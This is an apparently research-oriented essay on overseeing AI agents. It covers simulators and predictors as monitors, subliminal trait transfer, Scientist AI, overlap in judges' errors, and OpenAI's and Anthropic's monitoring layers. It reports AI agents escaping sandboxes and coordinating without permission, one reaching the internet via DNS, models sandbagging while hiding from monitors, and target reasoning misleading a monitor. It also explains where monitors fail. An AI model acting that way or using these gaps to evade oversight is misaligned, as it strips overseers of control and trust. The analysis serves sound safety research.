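*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) discusses two hypotheses about language models. According to the *simulator hypothesis*, a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text. For example, it may have to simulate the speakers' reasoning to predict the next line of a conversation. According to the *prediction orthogonality hypothesis*, a predictor can simulate agents with any goals. A model that continues an adventure story will put enemies in the hero's way because such stories have enemies, and it doesn't need a goal of harming the hero to do this. If both hypotheses are right, a predictor can contain an agent without sharing its goals.

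### Where the argument can fail

A simulator can sometimes predict an agent's output exactly without repeating the agent's computation. Suppose an agent adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. A simulator can get the same answer, 5,050, by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, without computing the running totals that are the agent's intermediate states. Shortcuts like this exist only for some computations, and the practical way to get a language model's exact reply is to run the model.

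However, overseers seldom need the exact reply. A detective doesn't have to want the money to predict that an embezzler will falsify the accounts. The detective can treat the embezzler's goal as a fact about someone else and reason from it. A simulator could reason about a target's goals in the same way, though it would miss details that a copy would get right.

Even a simulator that contains the agent does not have to answer on the agent's behalf. Christiano's simulated room contained Alice and Bob, but neither answered the overseer's questions. Similarly, a simulated agent shows the overseer how it would behave in an ordinary conversation, unless it recognises that it is being tested.

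Developers can also restrict the output to a yes-or-no forecast. This carries one bit, while a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 1,560, so a simulated agent has no room to argue with whoever reads the forecast. Bereska and Gavves mention a chatbot that convinced a Google engineer in 2022 that it was sentient, which it could hardly have done with a single bit. Restricting the output protects the reader from persuasion but doesn't make the forecast correct, and one wrong bit is enough to get a harmful action approved.

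Simulating an agent does not make the agent its own judge if something other than the simulation does the judging. In OpenAI's simulated releases, the candidate model supplied evidence about itself, and separate graders evaluated it. This separation is harder to maintain when one network both simulates and judges, because training it to reproduce the agent changes weights that it also uses for judging.

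### Avoiding detailed models of minds

In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed preventing the problem by building an advanced AI whose developers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. Arbital lists hazards of detailed modelling, including that a very detailed model of a human might itself be sapient and that an AI with a good model of its users could manipulate them. The restriction might also cover the AI's model of its own mind.

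Such an AI could still understand materials and technology very well, which Yudkowsky thought would be enough for some important achievements. He expected most of the other problems of building a safe AI to remain. The AI would also be limited as an overseer, because it could work out that a chemical process the target proposed would explode, but would have trouble telling whether the target knew that or what the target would try next.

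In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider using powerful predictors and managing what those predictors simulate. A developer might ask a predictor to continue a document that contains brilliant research. If the predictor treats a superintelligent AI with bad aims as the likely author, an accurate continuation is whatever that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of danger *simulation risk* and argue that it grows as developers ask for more impressive outputs, because those require less likely conditions.

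Suppose a predictor starts by giving a 1% chance that an AI wrote a document, and that research of a certain quality would appear in one in ten documents by such an AI but one in 10,000 by people. By Bayes' rule, seeing research of that quality raises the predictor's estimate that an AI wrote the document from 1% to about 91%. A request for an ordinary document, which people and the AI write equally often, would leave the estimate at 1%.

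Hubinger and colleagues note that choosing good inputs to condition a predictor on helps mainly when the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. A simulator used for oversight can't avoid the risk of simulating a malign AI by sticking to ordinary requests, because its task is to predict an AI that may have bad aims. It needs another way to keep those aims out of its judgements.

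### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best evidence that training on an agent's behaviour can transmit more than developers intend comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and other open models:

1. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells one copy of the model that it loves cats. This copy, the *teacher*, continues lists of three-digit numbers.
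2. A program discards every response that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. The researchers fine-tune another copy, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's animal. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought instead of numbers, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which misalignment also passed from teacher to student.

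The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. The 87% is a best case, since the paper reports results for each kind of student at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect.

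When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA adapter rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning could also produce transfer, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. These results correct part of the account given by Nief and colleagues, who had found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and had concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

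With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference for cats until Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to its adapter. It then acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. The researchers had expected that holding a student close to its original weights might protect it. They suggest that such limits favour simple explanations of the training data. A student limited in this way can't memorise thousands of number lists, and becoming slightly more like a cat lover may be a simple way to predict them.

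A student model may show its teacher's preference only when the system prompt matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter and the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of responses mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default prompt, only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. Testing these students with the default prompt alone would therefore have missed the preference.

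### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains how unrelated data could transmit a trait at all. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J describe how the network's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

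Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input whatever therefore can't, to a first approximation, move the student away from the teacher's direction of change.

For example, a network with two weights and one output might have J = (1, 2) on some meaningless input. If training has changed the teacher's weights by (0.3, −0.1), its output has risen by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the student's step is (0.1, 0.2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap with the teacher's change is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the step as a whole goes partly in the teacher's direction. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative.

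*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a step taken near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that a long training run stays aligned with the teacher's change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment of Cloud and colleagues to see what happens over a whole training run. They used a small network with 13 outputs, ten for recognising handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from 50,000 labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the three extra outputs of such a teacher change only because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs.

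The student started from the teacher's original weights and was trained on 60,000 images of random noise to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, despite training on none, compared with 10% for guessing. Results ranged from 26% to 76% over 100 runs.

Each training step moved the student only slightly toward recognising digits. Its updates had an average similarity of 0.0075 to the direction that would improve digit recognition, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But the similarity was positive in 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from every update, the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before but recognised only 10% of digits. Developers could not do this for an unknown trait, because they would need a measure of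 the trait to know which component to remove.

In language models, Blank and colleagues found that much of the trait passes from teacher to student as a *steering vector*, a single direction in activation space. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed over half of the behaviour. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

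In Qwen, students did not learn preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the directions for those animals couldn't change the model's stated favourite. The directions also seem specific to each model. Applying OLMo's own directions to OLMo, a model from another developer, made it worse at predicting the number lists Qwen had written.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found some. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and varied what teacher and student had in common. In the table below, a student counts as affected if it gave its teacher's favored animal a higher probability than any student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

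| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference in Pythia. The strongest cross-model results often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary training may transmit less.

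The advantage of sharing a model with the teacher mostly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its sampled numbers. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of this transfer was fairly direct, since the probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. After Tang and colleagues excluded the names, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million, though a little still passed between copies of the same model.

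### What this implies for a simulator

A developer who wants to build a simulator with little compute might add a low-rank adapter to the target's base model and fine-tune it on a large record of the target's behaviour. Sharing a base model, using a low-rank adapter and training on a lot of data all strengthened subliminal learning. Even if the developer removed every trace of misbehaviour from the record, the simulator might still learn harmful habits.

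Scrambling the record is also an unreliable safeguard. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then generated new lists from those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

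As with the perfect simulator of a flatterer, having the target's traits is a problem only if the same network also judges the target. None of these experiments tested whether the traits would influence that judgment. Their students learned to produce the teacher's outputs, whereas a simulator can learn to describe the target's behavior, for example by stating that it would flatter its user. Learning to describe an agent may transmit less of its character than learning to write as it does.

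The traits were also mostly simple preferences. Loving cats is very different from intending to cover for another model, and Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a trait with no single direction behind it may not be transmitted through numbers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a record of the target's real work would contain plenty of open evidence of its aims, which a simulator could learn without any hidden channel.

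Nief and colleagues' findings about context suggest a precaution: asking for verdicts under a prompt that never appears in the simulation training. Nobody has shown that this would keep a target's aims out of the verdicts, and a trait that doesn't show under one prompt may still be present. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identifies and blocks a transmitted trait even when the trait isn't known in advance. The experiments covered one model, with rank-8 adapters, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. A target that misbehaves only after a trigger would violate that assumption.

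### A predictor without aims of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, an overseer that could predict dangerous agents without becoming one. Its *world model* generates theories that explain the available data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They argue that a model of an agent need not be an agent itself, since a scientist can study deceptive people without deceiving anyone.

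The system is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs every theory by how probable the data make it. With data D, theories T and a question about y in situation x, the ideal answer is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) · P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose an agent asks to install a software update. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the agent is cooperative, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it is hiding something, in which case the chance is 30%. The overall risk is 0.09% + 3%, or about 3.1%. An overseer that considered only the likelier theory would put it at 0.1%.

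As a guardrail, Scientist AI would allow or block actions much as *SafePred* does, with people setting the limit on risk. With a limit of 1%, it would block the update. The standard of judgement therefore comes from outside the predictor, and this answers the last step of the collapse argument. The predictor must still estimate accurately how likely the agent is to be hiding something.

Bengio and colleagues think that an AI system could acquire agency through training. A model that imitates people may pick up human self-preservation along with human knowledge, and reinforcement learning rewards a system for pursuing goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, adds that training an assistant to please its users teaches it to care about the consequences of its outputs. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what people write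 and do, and its training objective wouldn't depend on how its answers affect the world.

A predictor with no goals could still influence events through self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a bank's customers might all read the same predictor's forecasts. If it forecasts a 90% chance that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it forecasts 5%, they leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor will give.

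Bengio and colleagues propose to fix this by asking what would happen in a world where the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect. That question has one answer, perhaps 10%. Their other precautions include avoiding any persistent memory that the system could use to carry a plan between queries, and choosing a training objective with a single best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, and so make it safer.

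An estimate of what the target would do without seeing a forecast is less useful when the target does see one, because it leaves out the forecast's effect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent handling an appeal to restore a video received a forecast of zero risk. It took this as confirmation that it had met all the preconditions and went ahead with its original plan.

### LawZero's safety case and its critics

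The design has since become more detailed. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act on the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In their design, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them.

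*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, argues that a disinterested predictor would be accurate and that its released answers would be safe. Both arguments assume that the predictor is honest, meaning that its answers depend only on its data, its initial assumptions and the class of models it can represent, and never on the effects of those answers. A separate deployment layer decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or check it against a guardrail first. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a formal safety case, although *Safety from Honesty* describes its arguments as semi-formal.

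Training a network that fits this description is the hard part. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with hidden goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument would be convincing if training picked a predictor at random, but training selects for accurate prediction. If simulating agents is a good way to predict them, training may favour networks with agents inside. The share of such networks among all possible ones is therefore weak evidence of how often training finds them.

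Bengio concedes that the approach doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He claims that the predictor might withhold something it knows but would not lie, and that its confident answers would therefore deserve trust. For a guardrail, withholding is safer than lying as long as the system treats a missing or uncertain answer as a reason to stop.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests building in that caution by having the predictor give a range of probabilities instead of one number, and having the guardrail act on the top of the range. If the guardrail's limit is 1% and an action's estimated risk is 0.8%, with a range from 0.5% to 4%, the guardrail would allow the action based on the single estimate. Using the top of the range, it would stop the action or refer the decision to someone else.

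*AI Safety* (2026) regards Scientist AI as one useful component among several, and argues that it needs independent verification and operational controls. Other critics doubt that its guarantees would hold in a real neural network. They also point out that a trustworthy predictor might arrive too late to oversee leading AI systems, because those systems are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match.

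## Separate models as monitors, and the errors they share

Developers already have agents to monitor, so they can't wait for a predictor of this kind and for now use ordinary language models. A monitor with its own weights stays the same when developers retrain the target, but it has less information about the target. For example, the outside monitor GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 on tasks where an observer using the assistant's own weights scored 0.907. Giving up that information makes sense only if the separate model errs on different cases, and models with different weights can still make the same mistakes.

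### Measuring how far mistakes overlap

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' mistakes to find out whether one model could usefully check the other. It starts from *error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. The measure counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance. Without that correction, two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would appear to agree on 82% of questions, because they would both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%.

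Error consistency has two weaknesses. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. The replacement, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), addresses both. For multiple-choice questions with n options each, it is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where

c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(n − 1)

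p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two, whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. κ is 1 when the models always agree, 0 when they agree as often as unrelated models would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

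Suppose two models each answer ten four-option questions, put all their probability on one option per question, and get six right. The expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. Both are right on five questions, each is right alone on one, and both are wrong on three. If they choose the same wrong option on two of those three, they agree on seven of the ten questions, and κ is about 0.49. If they choose different wrong options on all three, they agree on five, and κ is about 0.15. Error consistency is 0.58 in both cases.

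If one of these models oversaw the other by comparing the other's answers with its own, it would approve two of the other's four mistakes in the first case and none in the second.

CAPA is calculated from models' behaviour, not their weights, so even an exact copy of a model doesn't automatically score 1 against the original. A model that gave the right option 70% probability and each of three wrong options 10% on every question would score 0 against its own copy, because answers drawn from those probabilities would match only as often as chance predicts. The score rises when two models favour the same wrong options on the same questions.

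### Judges that share a mistake approve it

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, and researchers already knew that such judges favour their own answers. The usual precaution is to choose a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough, using nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 hard questions from a standard benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

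Every judge accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled its own. The average correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted was 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge more closely, so accuracy could explain part of the correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. The effect of similarity was generally larger for small judges.

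Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But the bias doesn't require a preference for similar models. If the judge makes the same mistake as the target, it will approve the target's false answer even when it judges as accurately as it can. The experiment shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable. It also covers only factual and reasoning questions, while a monitor of an AI agent has to decide whether an action was acceptable. Two models could agree about chemistry but differ about which actions are acceptable.

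More recent evidence on judges appears to conflict. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure of roughly two independent votes from nine judges suggests that judges are very alike. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites two other 2026 studies that emphasise their differences. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, and Norman and colleagues found that a judge near the top of one ranking of judges can place far lower in another.

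Both can be true, because judges can differ in strictness and still miss the same errors. Suppose a strict judge accepts 60 of 100 answers, including ten wrong ones, and a lenient judge accepts the same 60 and 20 more. The scores they give differ by 20 points, yet the lenient judge catches none of the strict judge's ten mistakes. To find out whether a second judge is worth having, developers need to check how it does on the cases the first one gets wrong.

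### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even after the adjustment for accuracy. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model's recorded answers with those of models from other developers in its group.

The researchers don't settle on a reason why more capable models make more similar errors. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main one. Capable models might have only the hardest questions left to get wrong, much as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail on the same difficult cases, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture were not clearly an exception.

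If the trend continues, monitors will become less independent as people rely on them more, because people also find it harder to spot the mistakes of more capable models. However, all 130 models date from before February 2025 and the questions were multiple-choice, so the findings are a poor basis for estimating how much the errors of current models overlap. They are still a good reason to measure the overlap in errors between a proposed monitor and its target.

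### What a second monitor can add

CAPA requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI agent can misbehave. Mahran, in a preprint with a single author, approaches the problem from theory. His *partition theory* describes an observer by the inputs it can't tell apart. Those inputs form a class, and the classes together form the observer's partition. Whatever the observer concludes must be the same for every input in a class. If P(s) is what the observer perceives when it receives input s, and its verdict is some function g of what it perceives, then

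P(s) = P(s′) implies g(P(s)) = g(P(s′))

When several monitors work together, two inputs stay in the same class only if every monitor groups them together. Mahran calls the resulting partition the *join*. So a new monitor adds something only if it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates.

Consider an agent that may read confidential files as long as it reports doing so. There are four possible inputs:

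| Input | File | Does the agent report reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public | Yes |
| B | Confidential | Yes |
| C | Public | No |
| D | Confidential | No |

Only D breaks the rule. The first monitor checks the file's label, so its classes are {A, C} and {B, D}. If the second monitor also checks only the label, the join has the same two classes. The pair still can't flag D without also flagging B, and adding ten more such monitors wouldn't help. If the second monitor checks the agent's report instead, its classes are {A, B} and {C, D}. The join then separates all four inputs, so the pair can identify D even though neither monitor can do so on its own.

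The monitors also need the right rule for combining their results. If the first monitor flags confidential files and the second flags missing reports, an alarm that sounds when either one flags something will sound for B, C and D, while an alarm that requires both will sound only for D. Mahran's criterion shows which distinctions the monitors can make as a group, but the developer still has to use them.

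The theory's main assumption is that an observer's output depends only on what it perceives of the present input. This excludes memory of earlier inputs and means that the same input always produces the same output, with any random choices counted as part of the input. Asking one judge the same question several times therefore adds no new distinctions, although in practice it can average out some random error.

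Mahran counts every route from input to output as perception, including copying. A language model that can repeat a transcript word for word therefore counts as distinguishing it from every other transcript, whether or not it understands any of them. A second reader of the same transcript can clearly be useful, because monitors often detect a difference but misjudge what it means. Taken literally, however, Mahran's criterion implies that a second reader could add nothing to such a model. Mahran accepts that telling two inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for handling them correctly.

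The criterion is more informative when monitors use different sources. For example, if an agent's transcript would look the same whether or not the agent had contacted an outside server, no monitor, however capable, can tell from the transcript whether it did, but a monitor with a record of network traffic can.

### Why tests can't show that an ability is missing

Partition theory also limits what an overseer can conclude from a target's failures. Suppose a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that some weaker model can. It can then work out how the weaker model would perceive each input and give the weaker model's reply. If it does this perfectly, no evaluator can distinguish the two by testing their behaviour.

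A model can't fake an ability it lacks. If it can't tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them alike, so when they require different replies it will get at least one wrong. For example, a model that knows how to pick locks can answer "I don't know" to every question about locks, but one that knows nothing about them can't give correct instructions on request. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can show that it lacks one only if the model cooperates.

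Reading the target's internals doesn't fully remove the problem. A probe can give different readings for two inputs only if the target's activations differ, and even then it may discard the difference and give the same reading.

This result shows what is possible for a model that stays fixed. It doesn't imply that *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is easy, because the weaker model's replies may be hard to work out and the strong model has to know which model to imitate. In 2025 sandbagging experiments by Li and colleagues, which Mahran cites, some models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and tried to hide what they were doing. The monitor caught most of the successful attempts to underperform, but it approved 16% to 36% of them when the models knew about it, compared with 2% to 6% when they didn't.

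Developers can also test a model by changing it. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, which would normally make their answers worse. When the models were told to underperform, the noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. An overseer needs access to the target's weights to run this test, so one that sees only transcripts has to rely on somebody else to run it.

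### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has used one model to monitor another for some time. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reviewed the company's coding agents after each session and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a larger system, published on 29 October, with four automated layers followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a report in a Spanish-language technology outlet, explains how they work:

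- Activation probes look for worrying patterns inside the target. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible at the cost of false alarms. Because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
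- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are watched most closely. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, they skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space.

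The layers differ in what they know about the target and in how independent they are of it:

| Layer | What it knows of the target | Independent errors? | Separate training? | Separate aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Part of its internal computation | Partly: they may catch what a reader misses, but only if the activations reveal it | Partly: they have their own weights but read the target's activations | Yes, since a small classifier has no aims |
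| Reviewer model | Recent text, reasoning and actions | Doubtful if it is a close relative of the target | Only if it didn't start as a copy of the target | Needs testing |
| Investigating agent | Full history, plus whatever its own code reveals | Better on facts it can check, doubtful on judgement | As for the reviewer | Needs testing |
| Network logs | Its effects on the network, nothing internal | Yes, for events the target can't keep out of the log | Yes, since a log has no training | Yes, though a model may interpret the log |

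The two middle layers are in doubt because developers commonly build monitors from their own models, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out. Two models from one company may share training data, methods and even an original set of weights. Monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators test separately whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent and whether they can be trusted. A monitor that passes the second test by recognising every staged attack could still fail the third by covering for a real one.

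Network logs are valuable because the target can't write them. Mahran shows that when an overseer checks a source the target controls, such as its own transcript, against others it can't influence, the target can hide only what all the other sources miss. For example, an agent that uploads data to an outside server can't hide that it went online if the log records the connection. But if the log records only the size and destination of each transfer, the agent could upload stolen files and describe them as a routine backup to the same server. The protection also disappears if nobody compares the sources or if the agent gains control of the log.

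### Layers in sequence

Each layer mostly examines what the previous one flagged. This saves computation and removes false alarms, but later layers can't catch a bad case that an earlier one missed. Suppose the reviewer and the investigating agent each miss 10% of bad cases. Of every 1,000 bad cases, both flag 810 if their misses are unrelated and 900 if their misses are identical. Independent misses therefore make the sequence catch less, the opposite of the earlier calculation, in which either check could raise the alarm. To benefit from independent monitors, a developer has to let at least some of them examine the same activity in parallel.

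OpenAI's 5% random sample does this on a small scale. It catches few of the cases that the probes miss, but it helps estimate how many there are. If the reviewer finds four bad cases in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 80. The estimate leaves out anything the reviewer would also miss. Each layer also gets many chances to catch a long incident, since an agent that breaks out of its environment usually has to take a series of suspicious actions.

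The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was an incident of this kind. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their isolated environment. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on that test, so we cannot infer from the incident how well they would have judged the agents' behaviour.

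OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and, as Business Today also reports, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack and knew what the attack looked like. Live agents might also change their behaviour in response to a monitor, which recorded agents can't do.

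A real case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents running on the same model worked together without permission. A developer can't assume that a monitor built from that model would have had separate aims and reported the agents, though the attack doesn't show that it would have joined them.

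OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes other protections that don't depend on a monitor's judgement, including restricted environments and network barriers that cut whole computing clusters off from the internet. These can also fail, as they did in July, but not because they share the target's idea of what is acceptable.

### Anthropic's weaker monitors

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a different choice of monitor. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the monitors are weaker than the target model and review transcripts of internal use after the work is done. The transcripts show what the target wrote and did but not what it computed, and the review comes too late to prevent the actions they record. Anthropic believes that monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it gives no percentages.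 For some other traffic, it reviews only a 0.2% sample. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* and Diario TI report that outside reviewers found incomplete coverage in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

A weaker monitor has two possible advantages. It is less likely to be capable of carrying out a hidden plan of its own, which makes its aims easier to trust. It may also make different mistakes, since Goel and colleagues expect a less accurate model to resemble a highly capable one less closely. But it makes more mistakes overall and may not understand what the target is doing. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity influences small judges more than large ones, which is another reason for caution.

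Some evidence suggests that a weaker model can have knowledge a stronger one lacks. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models on particular tasks, then used their answers, including the mistakes, to train larger ones. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 percentage points below the small supervisors because the supervisors had been trained on the tasks. The larger models then gained 7.4 points on average. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, though this relationship was much weaker after the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy.

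In cases where the small supervisor was right and a large model trained on the true answers was wrong, large models trained by the supervisor were right 42.2% of the time, so they must have learned something from the supervisor. But the small models had one to three billion weights, the large ones had seven to nine billion, and researchers could check the answers to all the tasks. The gap between a monitor and an advanced agent could be much wider, and nobody has shown that the weaker model's extra knowledge would include signs of misbehaviour.

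### When the target's reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor can also lose independence through what it reads. Diario TI reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning probably included justifications for the actions that led the monitor not to flag them.

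In this case, more information about the target made the monitor much worse. The two models didn't need to share weights or aims for this to happen, because the target's reasoning gave the monitor the target's view of the situation, including any errors in it. An accountant who reads a manager's explanation before looking at the figures runs a similar risk.

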